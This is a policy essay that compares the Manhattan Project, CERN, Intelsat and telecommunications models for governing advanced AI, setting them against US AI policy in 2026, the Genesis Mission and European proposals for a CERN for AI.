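# Manhattan Project, CERN or telecommunications: which institutional model fits advanced general-purpose AI

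## What the models are and how to compare them

Proposals for who should build and control advanced general-purpose AI often borrow an institutional model from an earlier technology. An institutional model is a pattern for who owns a technology, funds it, makes decisions about it and gets to use it. Three organisations come up often. In the Manhattan Project, the United States government built the atomic bomb in secret, using companies as contractors. CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of mostly European governments fund and run together. Intelsat was the organisation through which governments jointly owned a commercial satellite network. Telephone service supplies a fourth model, the common carrier, which is a private company that must by law serve all customers on fair and equal terms.

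*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a rival model that is closer to how companies build AI now. Companies would develop AGI under government rules, and investors from all countries could buy shares in them.

People turn to precedents partly because nobody has yet run a public institution that builds AI of this kind, and a design on paper cannot show that rival governments would pay their dues or accept being outvoted. A past case can at least show that such an arrangement is possible. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Hadshar call the satellite organization Intelsat a "proof of concept" for several governments building a commercially and strategically important technology together.

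In LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a survey of the metaphors in AI policy, Maas counts 55 analogies for the technology, including a brain, an alien, electricity and nuclear weapons. The choice of analogy can have lasting effects. For over a decade, the American military framed the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. According to Maas, that framing enlarged the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. But the influence of metaphors is limited. Maas also cites a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Most people in both groups favoured law-and-order policies, but the majority was smaller in the "virus" group, which gave more weight to policies modelled on public health.

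People who compare AI to an institution may make assumptions they never state. Those who call for a Manhattan Project have more or less assumed that AI is a weapon and that there is a race to build it, while those who call for a CERN have assumed that developing AI is a scientific project.

### AGI, weights and compute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system, or a group of systems, that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. Definitions differ in how capable the AI must be. Forethought's definition requires it to match the most capable humans. Bostrom uses "transformative AI" to mean AGI capable enough that its full deployment could profoundly affect the economy, the labour market and national security. The threshold affects the choice of institution, because AI would reach a lower threshold sooner, leaving less time to negotiate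 a treaty.

"Superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond AGI that exceeds human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). But on September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order didn't change the existing legal definitions, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, so an American official who speaks of super intelligence may mean an ordinary chatbot.

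An institution for advanced AI would have to own or guard two things, model weights and compute. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. Because weights are a file, a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, which is impossible with a satellite. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models. It is easier to control because it requires physical chips and data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide, so a government can tax them or stop their export. Frontier models are the most capable models in existence at a given time, and they also tend to need the most compute.

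### Building the technology and policing it

Many proposals for "an institution for AI" concern bodies that would never build anything. Maas and Villalobos surveyed the field in 2023, in LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, and found 49 proposals for new international bodies. They sorted these into seven types by function:

- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and setting norms
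- coordinating policy and regulation
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- stabilisation and emergency response
- joint international research
- distributing benefits or access

Only joint research clearly involves making the technology, though a body that distributes access might have to run some of it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) has a shorter list with the same divide. A commission to establish expert consensus and an organisation to set safety standards would work outside the laboratories, while a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to spread access and an "AI Safety Project" to do research would work directly with the models.

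An inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could inspect a state laboratory, a shared one or a private company, so it is a mistake to treat the two kinds of body as competitors. Bostrom divides governance into ownership and control of the projects, and the rules that governments impose on the sector. The Manhattan Project, CERN, Intelsat and open investment are models of ownership and control. The telephone model covers both parts, since it combines private ownership with a legal duty to serve.

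The 2023 survey predates both the Forethought report on Intelsat and Bostrom's paper, but its warning about precedents is still relevant. Maas and Villalobos argue that proposals based on organisations founded decades ago may underestimate how much world politics has changed since. States now prefer extending existing norms and adapting existing bodies to founding new ones, and American policy has shifted from treaties towards non-binding agreements. Anyone proposing a new Intelsat therefore has to explain why governments would found one now, as well as why it worked in 1964.

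### Five questions for every model

The models differ on many points, but five questions bring out most of what matters.

- Who owns it? The owner holds the weights and the data centres, and has first claim on the profits.
- Who pays? Taxpayers, member governments, customers and investors tolerate different costs and expect different things in return.
- Who decides? Someone has to settle what to train, when to release it and when to stop.
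- Who gets access? A model might serve one government, the member states, paying customers or everybody.
- Who is barred from building a rival? A project can be well run and still fail in its purpose if a competitor with fewer scruples gets there first.

An answer to one question does not settle the others, so it is not enough to ask whether a project is public or private. The US government typically owns no part of defence firms such as Lockheed Martin or Boeing. But Bostrom points out that it has more say over such firms than over most private businesses, because it is their main customer, grants their security clearances, restricts what they may share with foreigners and stations its own staff in their plants.

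No model will be best on every criterion. Bostrom lists a dozen or so aims that people bring to the subject, including democratic oversight, national security, economic efficiency, safety and fair sharing of benefits, and argues that no structure can fully achieve them all. On his view, each model should be compared with alternatives that have some realistic chance of being adopted. This rule is sensible, but it favours existing arrangements, and Bostrom's own model is the closest to them.

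### What an analogy has to show

Maas holds that a metaphor cannot be wrong in itself, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems right for calling AI a brain or an alien. But someone who proposes an institutional model for AI is predicting that an arrangement that worked before would work again, and that prediction can be wrong.

A past case supports a prediction about AI only if it resembles AI in the features that made the institution work and does not differ from AI in a way that would make the institution fail. General similarities, such as both technologies being powerful, expensive and frightening, do not satisfy either condition.

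An analogy can look good and still fail because the new case lacks the feature that made the old one work. Computer security offers an example from outside the institutional debate. Researchers have long published the flaws they find in software, and this has traditionally helped defenders more than attackers because the software's maker could issue a patch. Some people have argued by analogy that AI developers should publish powerful models too. But Maas observes that when an AI model exploits weaknesses in society, such as people's readiness to believe a convincing fake, a patch may be very costly or may not exist.

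CERN could draw staff from many countries partly because espionage is not a major concern in fundamental physics. Bostrom expects theft of code and models to be critically important in some AGI scenarios, so advocates of the CERN model would need to explain what would replace that openness or why keeping it would do no harm.

Forethought's report lists several differences between satellites and AGI: the stakes are higher for AGI, military uses matter more, governments have so far had a smaller role in development, and the United States depends more on its allies than it did for satellites. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that some of these differences make a joint project more fitting. Dependence on allies is the clearest example, since a country that needs its partners' talent and resources has more reason to offer them a share. The military difference is harder to dismiss. Armed forces built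 their own satellite systems and left Intelsat for commercial use, and it is doubtful that military and commercial AGI could be separated so neatly.

Even an analogy that holds up is limited evidence. Intelsat shows that a multilateral project can succeed, but one case can't show how often such projects would. For this or a similar reason, MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim that a multilateral project is the right approach, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project.

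### The arrangement in force in December 2026

Any of these institutional models would have to replace or grow out of the current arrangement. In the United States, companies build the frontier AI models, and the federal government relies mostly on promises. The main one is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Accord has also been described as "morally binding" (e.g. Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026), meaning that no court will enforce it.

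Officials met the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on December 3, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post. Each company agreed that by December 31, 2026, it would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the same date.

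Earlier, in a June 2026 executive order, Trump encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to an advanced model before its release. Drafts of the order had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

Before the Accord existed, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organisations called for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits in a September 16 letter to Senate leaders. They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The Accord's signatories have since agreed to hire outside auditors, but that commitment is also voluntary.

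Binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

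Congress has passed none of the three serious AI bills before it. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act is the loosest and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

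All three would leave stronger state laws in force. This is a quick shift from June, when a bipartisan draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Hashim and colleagues say in passing that MONITOR's approval rule would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the government has more say over releases than the word "voluntary" suggests, and no law defines or limits its role.

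At present, companies and their shareholders own the models, and investors and customers pay for them. Managers and boards make the decisions, subject to state law and whatever informal influence the White House has. Access goes mainly to customers, though the government gets early access when a company agrees to it. Neither the Accord nor the state laws bar anyone from building a frontier model, and the main barrier to rivals is cost. The bills would tighten the rules on release and, in one case, on the pace of development. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the bills would change who owns the laboratories, which is where the historical models differ most from present practice.

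## One government builds it in secret: the Manhattan Project model

The Manhattan Project model would take more away from AI companies than the other models would. One government would command the work on frontier AI and keep it secret, with companies as its contractors. The government would hold or guard the weights and decide who could use them.

### How the wartime project worked

The United States Army took over the atomic bomb programme in the summer of 1942. In September it gave command to Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had just overseen construction of the Pentagon. Groves answered to a small committee and to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, who answered to President Roosevelt. Within days Groves had secured the right to claim scarce materials such as steel and copper ahead of other war programmes.

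Companies did most of the building and ran the factories. DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran the two main uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The University of California held the contract for Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer designed the bombs. The government owned the sites, the plants and the bombs. The Army built and guarded the towns where the workers lived. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, credits the Army with creating the protected space in which the scientists could work.

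The three sites were roughly a thousand miles or more apart, and Groves compartmentalized information so that, in principle, each worker learned only what the job required. At Oak Ridge, thousands of young women adjusted the dials of machines that separated uranium, and many learned what the machines were for only after the attack on Hiroshima. Los Alamos was a partial exception, because Oppenheimer insisted that its scientists discuss one another's problems at a regular meeting. Compartmentalization suits a factory better than a research group, and an AI project would involve a great deal of research.

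The project cost about $2 billion by the end of the war. Congress mostly did not know what it was funding, because the War Department hid the project inside larger Army budgets. A few congressional leaders learned of it in 1944. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about the Hanford plant in 1943 and dropped the inquiry at Stimson's request. He later served nearly three months as Vice President without learning what the plant made. Stimson mentioned the weapon to him on April 12, 1945, the day Roosevelt died. Stimson and Groves briefed him fully on April 25, less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

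The project had one military goal, and its leaders all agreed on what would count as reaching it. The Army ran the programme until the end of 1946, when a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over. By then Congress had excluded Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

Timing also helped. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), an academic paper on when a similar push could produce AGI, puts the turning point at about 1942. By then physicists had settled the main theoretical questions, and the rest was engineering that money could speed up. Similarly, a 2025 article in The National Interest argued that today's enthusiasts mistake decades of scientific preparation for three years of frantic work. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* judged AGI research much less mature than nuclear physics was just before the project, but it predates every current frontier model.

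### The case for an AI version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest early case for this model in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), though mainly as a forecast that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the government to act late and then abruptly, as it did with the atomic bomb. In 1939 Albert Einstein sent Roosevelt a warning that the physicist Leo Szilard had drafted, and officials responded by forming a committee. Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. The committee then ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible, and the full effort began only in December 1941.

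Aschenbrenner also argues that a government project would be the least bad option, and much of his argument concerns theft. He doubts that any private company could protect the weights of a superintelligent model if Chinese intelligence made stealing them its top priority. Staff would need extreme vetting, constant monitoring and rooms built for classified work, and the data centres would need physical protection that only a government can provide. He thinks security alone is nearly enough reason to choose a government project, because safety precautions achieve little if a less careful rival has the same model.

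This has some independent support. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), the research organisation RAND found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. But the government could help without taking command of AI development, since security agencies could protect AI companies as they already protect privately owned defence firms.

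A single project would also pool the people and compute now divided among rival firms. Aschenbrenner wants to bring the best Western scientists and every available GPU, the type of chip used to train AI, into one effort. The core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location.

Aschenbrenner thinks no chief executive should have sole command of superintelligence, which he expects to be, at least at first, the most powerful military weapon in existence. The US military could already seize power, but he argues that courts, laws and habits that have lasted for centuries prevent it, including the readiness of generals to refuse illegal orders. By contrast, he writes that the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023.

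The most interesting argument for this model is that a lead over China could give developers time to be cautious. Suppose safety tests on a new model give ambiguous results, and the developers want to delay the next training run by three months. A company that waits alone loses ground to its American competitors, so all of them would have to agree to wait. A single national project has only foreign rivals to worry about, and if it is far enough ahead, it can wait three months and still be in the lead.

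This depends on having a lead, knowing about it and being willing to give it up. The wartime record is discouraging. The United States raced largely because it feared a German bomb. But according to a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, German leaders had decided against an all-out effort in June 1942 because they expected it to take three or four years. The Americans had a long lead and did not know it. When it became clear that Germany had no bomb, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but nearly everyone else carried on.

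A secret project's lead might also be short. Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord cites Soviet spying on the bomb project to argue that key ideas would leak even from a project as secure as Los Alamos. Rival teams would stay close behind, and the leading team would have very little time for safety work if it had put that work off until the end.

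The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was the first official body to take up the idea. In its November 2024 report, it recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority for the supplies they need, much as Groves had obtained for the bomb. The recommendation included nothing like Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of the lead to work on safety.

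### Contractors or state ownership

Nationalisation means a government takes ownership or direct control of private companies. Most American advocates of a Manhattan Project for AI want something looser. Aschenbrenner says the project need not look like "literal nationalization", and compares it to the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The labs, the cloud providers and the government might form a joint venture. The labs would merge into it more or less voluntarily, though refusing would be difficult.

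This would leave companies with more than their wartime predecessors had. Private firms help to make parts of nuclear weapons, but the government has never let one keep a finished weapon. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that his version is "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. He also expects companies to sell civilian products once the early danger has passed, as Boeing used its experience building bombers to develop the 707 airliner.

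| | Wartime project | Contractor partnership for AI | Full nationalisation of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the technology | Government | Companies or a joint venture, under government direction | Government |
| Who does the research | Mostly university and company staff under contract | Company staff with security clearances | Public employees or a state company |
| Position of private owners | Kept their firms and worked under contract | Keep their shares | Lose their shares, with or without compensation |
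| Civilian sales | None during the war | Companies resume them when the government allows | Government decides |

The government also has more limited ways to intervene. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a path that starts with better security at the labs, public money for data centres and export controls on chips, and may or may not end in a national project. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government caused two of the most capable American models to become unavailable worldwide for 18 days. So the government can already get a model withdrawn without owning its developer.

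The US government may come to own part of an AI company anyway. In July, Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026) mocked Republicans over Trump's talk of federal stakes in AI companies. OpenAI was reportedly discussing a 5 percent stake. A stake that size would give the Treasury some of the profits but would not give the government control of the company.

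The call for outright seizure has come from the left. The journalist Spencer Ackerman published *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) on October 30. Many readers took it for a bailout plan, and one pointed out that France had paid owners enormous sums when it nationalised industries in the 1980s. On November 2 Ackerman republished the column as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), with an introduction in which he said the owners should get nothing.

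Ackerman agrees with Aschenbrenner that private executives hold something like a weapon of mass destruction, but he sees no need to beat China to it. His concern is sovereignty, meaning whether the public or a few very rich men will control a technology that could take people's jobs and perhaps their lives. He cites a draft bill from Anthropic under which, as he describes it, regulators would step in only over a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

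Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President require companies to put government orders first. That power falls well short of taking a company's shares, and the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property. Ackerman also objects that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state, but a seizure under a defence law could hand the models to security agencies. He would need some other public owner, which Congress would probably have to create.

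In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects both government control and government ownership of AI. He observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs. This pattern is a reason to be wary of such calls, but it can't show that AI is like the earlier technologies.

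### What Washington started: the Genesis Mission

The Trump administration took up the comparison early. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Rebecca Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). His department, which inherited the wartime laboratories, later declared in a social media post that AI "is the next Manhattan Project" (quoted in Angry Planet, *Which Way to Armageddon?*).

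On November 24, 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission*, which called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The same day, the White House announced in *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* that the legacy of the Apollo Program had inspired the mission. Apollo was a civilian programme that broadcast the first Moon landing live. If both precedents fit, the comparison was about scale and national purpose and had little to do with how to organise the work.

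The Mission is meant to speed up science. The order requires the Energy Department to build a platform that connects its supercomputers and commercial cloud computing to the government's scientific data. Researchers would use it to train models for particular scientific fields, run AI agents that test hypotheses, and direct robotic laboratories. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges in areas such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. Within 270 days, it had to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one of them, if Congress supplied the money.

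A year later, the White House's stated goal was to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the Mission, denied reports that his office was diverting other research funds to it. The Energy Department has deployed AI agents across the national laboratories and is working towards a broader network of them, Dille (2026) reported on December 3 in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*.

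The grants show that the programme is meant to advance scientific research. In October the department announced 12 larger awards worth $159 million, completing a first-year group of 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence for Science*, 2026). Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer replica of a fusion device, the University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will lead work on AI that designs and runs particle accelerators.

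None of this is a state AGI project. Trump did not direct anyone to build AGI, and his order left the frontier labs in private hands. Classification rules apply to parts of the platform, but the department publishes its awards and funds universities. The order also does not bar anyone from building a competing system.

Support also flows in the opposite direction from the Manhattan Project, in which Groves paid companies to build what the government wanted. Eleven companies have now committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the Mission's consortium, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission Consortium*). The total is about eight times the $293 million in one of the Mission's main calls for research teams, though credits and tools cost the companies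 less than cash would. The government is mainly a user of commercial AI here, and the companies gain access to prestigious scientific work.

The Mission could still make a state project easier to start. It gives the Energy Department experience in vetting users, protecting models and sharing computers with AI companies, and the order refers to "dramatic acceleration in AI development" as well as AI use. But a later administration would still have to decide to build AGI, fund it and bring in the companies.

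### Gibbons on command and release

Gibbons, a political scientist who works on nuclear weapons, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks talk of a new Manhattan Project obscures the government's need for time to prepare for the dangers of advanced AI.

Gibbons finds the comparison with nuclear weapons helpful on the question of who decides. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies also make momentous decisions as individuals when they release a model. The comparison breaks down after that decision, because nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. A nuclear weapon kills when someone fires it, whereas a released model does harm later, when people use it, for example, to attack infrastructure or develop a biological weapon.

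Gibbons is writing here about company heads, but the point also counts against Aschenbrenner's "sane chain of command", because the American nuclear chain ends in one person. If the trouble with Sam Altman is that one man decides, moving the decision to the White House may leave that problem in place. Polling shows that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch, and some members of Congress have proposed limits on it. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch.

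Advocates can fairly reply that voters can remove a president, and that Congress and the courts can restrain one, at least in principle. They can also argue that Gibbons's point about release supports state control, because a closed project could keep its most dangerous models from the public until it had defences ready. But everyone else would go without those models in the meantime, including people trying to build defences outside the project.

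The first answer works only if Congress and the courts know what is going on, and in the 1940s they mostly did not. Aschenbrenner accepts this and proposes that Congress know about the project and that the Senate confirm its key officials. That would make it less like the Manhattan Project and more like today's nuclear arsenal, which the public knows about even though its designs are secret. This seems a clear improvement, but the project would lose the freedom from political argument that helped the Manhattan Project move quickly.

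Secrecy can also stop people inside a project from being heard. In July 1945 Szilard gathered about 70 signatures from project scientists on a petition urging Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly stated surrender terms. It went through official channels, and Truman almost certainly never saw it. Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* treats the whole project as a warning about what happens when the state conscripts science and rivalry replaces open inquiry. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz reviews, similarly conclude that secrecy can badly damage policy deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs. This is a particular concern for an AI project, because the staff who first notice a model behaving strangely may be junior and may not be cleared to tell anyone outside their compartment.

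A declared national project could itself reduce the time that Gibbons pleads for. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* predicts that such a project would alarm other countries and leave little room for caution. Advocates reply that China is already racing and that a unified project would at least be able to slow down. Both predictions are plausible, and nobody has tested either. The project's design would matter a good deal, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that a careless or insecure project could do more harm to national security than leaving things as they are.

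### Tooze on private business

The economic historian Adam Tooze discussed the comparison in the Financial Times in October 2026 and quoted the column the next day in a newsletter, *Against historic normalization*. Tooze thinks people compare AI to the Manhattan Project because the story is consoling. It is a story about brilliant, troubled scientists who helped to defeat fascism, and everyone knows how it ended.

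For Tooze, the decisive difference is "political economy". In the full column, which Al Bayan published in Arabic (2026), he describes the Manhattan Project as the perfect example of industrial policy run by state experts. AI instead developed in the private sector, out of the technical and commercial logic of search engines and advertising. Technology companies first funded it from their large cash reserves. As the race towards AGI grew more expensive, they turned to Wall Street, which tied AI's fate to the financial markets.

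This changes who speaks for the technology. Physicists who warned about the bomb had no shares in it, but when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of existential risk and ask for rules on the pace of development, Tooze notes, people immediately suspect them of trying to protect a fragile monopoly. This also changes the economic consequences of stopping. In the newsletter, Tooze passes on a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

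An advocate could reply that a technology's origins do not settle who should control it later. Aschenbrenner grants that startups turned AI from an academic pursuit into a commercial success, which no government had done, but he claims the same startups are unfit to handle superintelligence. Private firms were also heavily involved in the American war effort, and Boeing's B-29 bomber cost more to develop than the atomic bomb. Tooze himself accepts that private contractors received much of the money spent on the later nuclear arms race and lobbied to keep the spending going.

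*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a direct reply to Aschenbrenner, makes a stronger objection based on private business. It argues that many companies will use AI as an input to thousands of ordinary products, so a government could protect its military uses without controlling the whole industry, as it does with other technologies. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that countries will gain most from AGI by applying it well, not by merely possessing a "wonder weapon." Aschenbrenner's answer is that nuclear technology also had civilian uses, which had to wait until the military emergency was over. This would be convincing if AGI arrived suddenly and gave its first owner a decisive military advantage, but if it arrives gradually, through products that people already depend on, the government would be taking over a working industry.

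The financial part of Tooze's argument is a stronger objection to a contractor partnership than to full nationalisation. A partnership still has shareholders and the pressure to keep growing, even if the military is involved. A state that owned the labs outright could halt a training run without considering the share price. But it would first have to buy or seize some of the most valuable companies in the world, and that could set off the crash that makes stopping so costly now.

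## Governments share a public laboratory: the CERN model

The CERN model reverses most of the Manhattan Project's rules. Several governments pay for a civilian laboratory, run it together and publish its findings. CERN's own rules come from its Convention, a treaty that twelve European states signed in Paris in 1953.

### The rules in the CERN Convention

Physicists study the smallest parts of matter by smashing particles together in accelerators. By 1950 the United States had accelerators that no single European country could match, and European physicists were moving there to use them. Twelve European governments decided to build an accelerator together. CERN's first large machine, the Proton Synchrotron, started up in 1959. Its largest today, the Large Hadron Collider, runs in a 27-kilometre tunnel under the French-Swiss border.

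The member states govern CERN through a Council in which each has one vote. Ordinary matters need a simple majority, some larger decisions need two-thirds, and admitting a new member requires a unanimous vote. Contributions depend on national income, averaged over three years, and the Council can cap any country's share. Germany pays roughly a fifth of the total but has the same vote as Slovakia. A state loses its vote if it falls too far behind on its dues, and it has no vote on optional programmes it stays out of.

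Article II of CERN's convention contains the two rules that would be hardest to carry over to AI. CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

Governments share CERN's machines, but most of the research stays with the universities. Most of the physicists who use CERN work for universities and institutes around the world. These thousands of visiting scientists design the experiments and analyse the data. CERN's own staff are largely engineers and technicians who build and run the machines.

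Particle physics makes these rules easy to accept. Countries can share findings about the Higgs boson without losing markets to rivals, and a large member that loses a vote on the next detector has not lost much. The World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented at CERN in 1989, did have enormous commercial value. CERN put the software in the public domain in 1993, and companies elsewhere, most of them American, made the money. Governments that had paid for an AI laboratory might be less willing to let companies elsewhere profit from its work.

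### Four proposals with one name

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a CERN for AI in 2017, and Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, took up the idea in 2024. Between those dates, people used the name for plans with little in common. Darryl Wright, who compared the plans for a course on AI governance in 2023, found some of them vague and often could not tell whether they aimed for safer AI or more capable AI. He also warned that the comparison with CERN may give people a false sense that they already know how to build such an organisation.

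The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the name. They cover four different ideas:

- a joint project to build frontier models, which in its strongest form would absorb all frontier development
- a publicly funded competitor to the commercial labs, usually a European one
- an international centre for safety research and testing
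- shared computing power for researchers and firms that cannot afford their own

The first idea is the most far-reaching. A 2023 proposal called MAGIC would create a single international facility for the most advanced AI and legally ban such work anywhere else. Few people openly argue for this, perhaps because the leading companies would have to stop that work.

A safety centre would leave the companies alone and study their models. Marcus has come to favour this version. After the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, Chatham House, a London policy institute, observed that several countries had founded national AI safety institutes but that no single global institution was promoting or researching safer AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* also bases its "AI Safety Project" on CERN. But the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that have the most capable models, and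 those companies have commercial and security reasons not to let outsiders study their models closely.

Shared computing is the closest of the four to what CERN does, since users would bring their own research and the institution would run the machines. The European Union already does this on a modest scale through its AI Factories, which give start-ups and academics time on public supercomputers. In early 2025 von der Leyen extended the CERN comparison to much larger "gigafactories". The EU is now offering companies €10 billion to build seven of them, according to the Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). The comparison is now a loose one, because the EU would be subsidising data centres built by companies, whereas CERN is a laboratory founded by treaty in which each member has one vote.

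### The Centre for Future Generations' plan

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is the most detailed plan for a public competitor. It proposes an institution for "trustworthy general-purpose AI" that would study how models work and why they fail, scale up the most promising methods into large models, build applications for neglected problems and develop hardware. The institution would not have to lead the field at first, but its founders would design it to be capable of doing so eventually.

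The institution would devote at least a quarter of its computing power and staff spending to fundamental research, because otherwise managers would drift towards quick results. It would also expect most of its programmes to fail. If one in ten met its goal, that should justify the rest.

The plan is modelled mainly on ARPA, the American defence research agency (now DARPA) that built the forerunner of the internet, and takes little from CERN. ARPA gives programme directors a few years, a budget and wide freedom to fund whoever can help. CFG would add a check used at ARIA, a similar British agency, where new directors spend three months defending their plans to the agency's leaders and outside experts before they get that freedom.

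ARPA works mostly through outside teams, which suits open research but not secret work or long engineering projects. The institution would therefore have two tracks, one in which directors coordinate universities and companies across Europe, and one staffed by permanent in-house teams. The in-house teams would do work that needs years of close collaboration, such as building large models, or that might have military uses, such as research on AI for cybersecurity. The most sensitive programmes would almost always be in-house, with very little outside involvement.

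Three boards would oversee all this. A Member Representative Board would guard the mission, and two advisory boards of independent experts, one on mission alignment and one on scaling and deployment, would check the work and report publicly. Member countries would keep final control. The founders would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Membership would have tiers, so more countries could join later without access to the most sensitive technology. CERN also has associate members, but they can read the same published results as everyone else, while under CFG's plan a country's access to results could depend on its tier.

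Petropoulos and colleagues recommend setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a research partnership that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The EU already runs its public supercomputers through one, called EuroHPC. A Joint Undertaking would avoid years of negotiating a new treaty and would make the laboratory an EU body, whereas CERN is a separate organisation that answers only to its member states.

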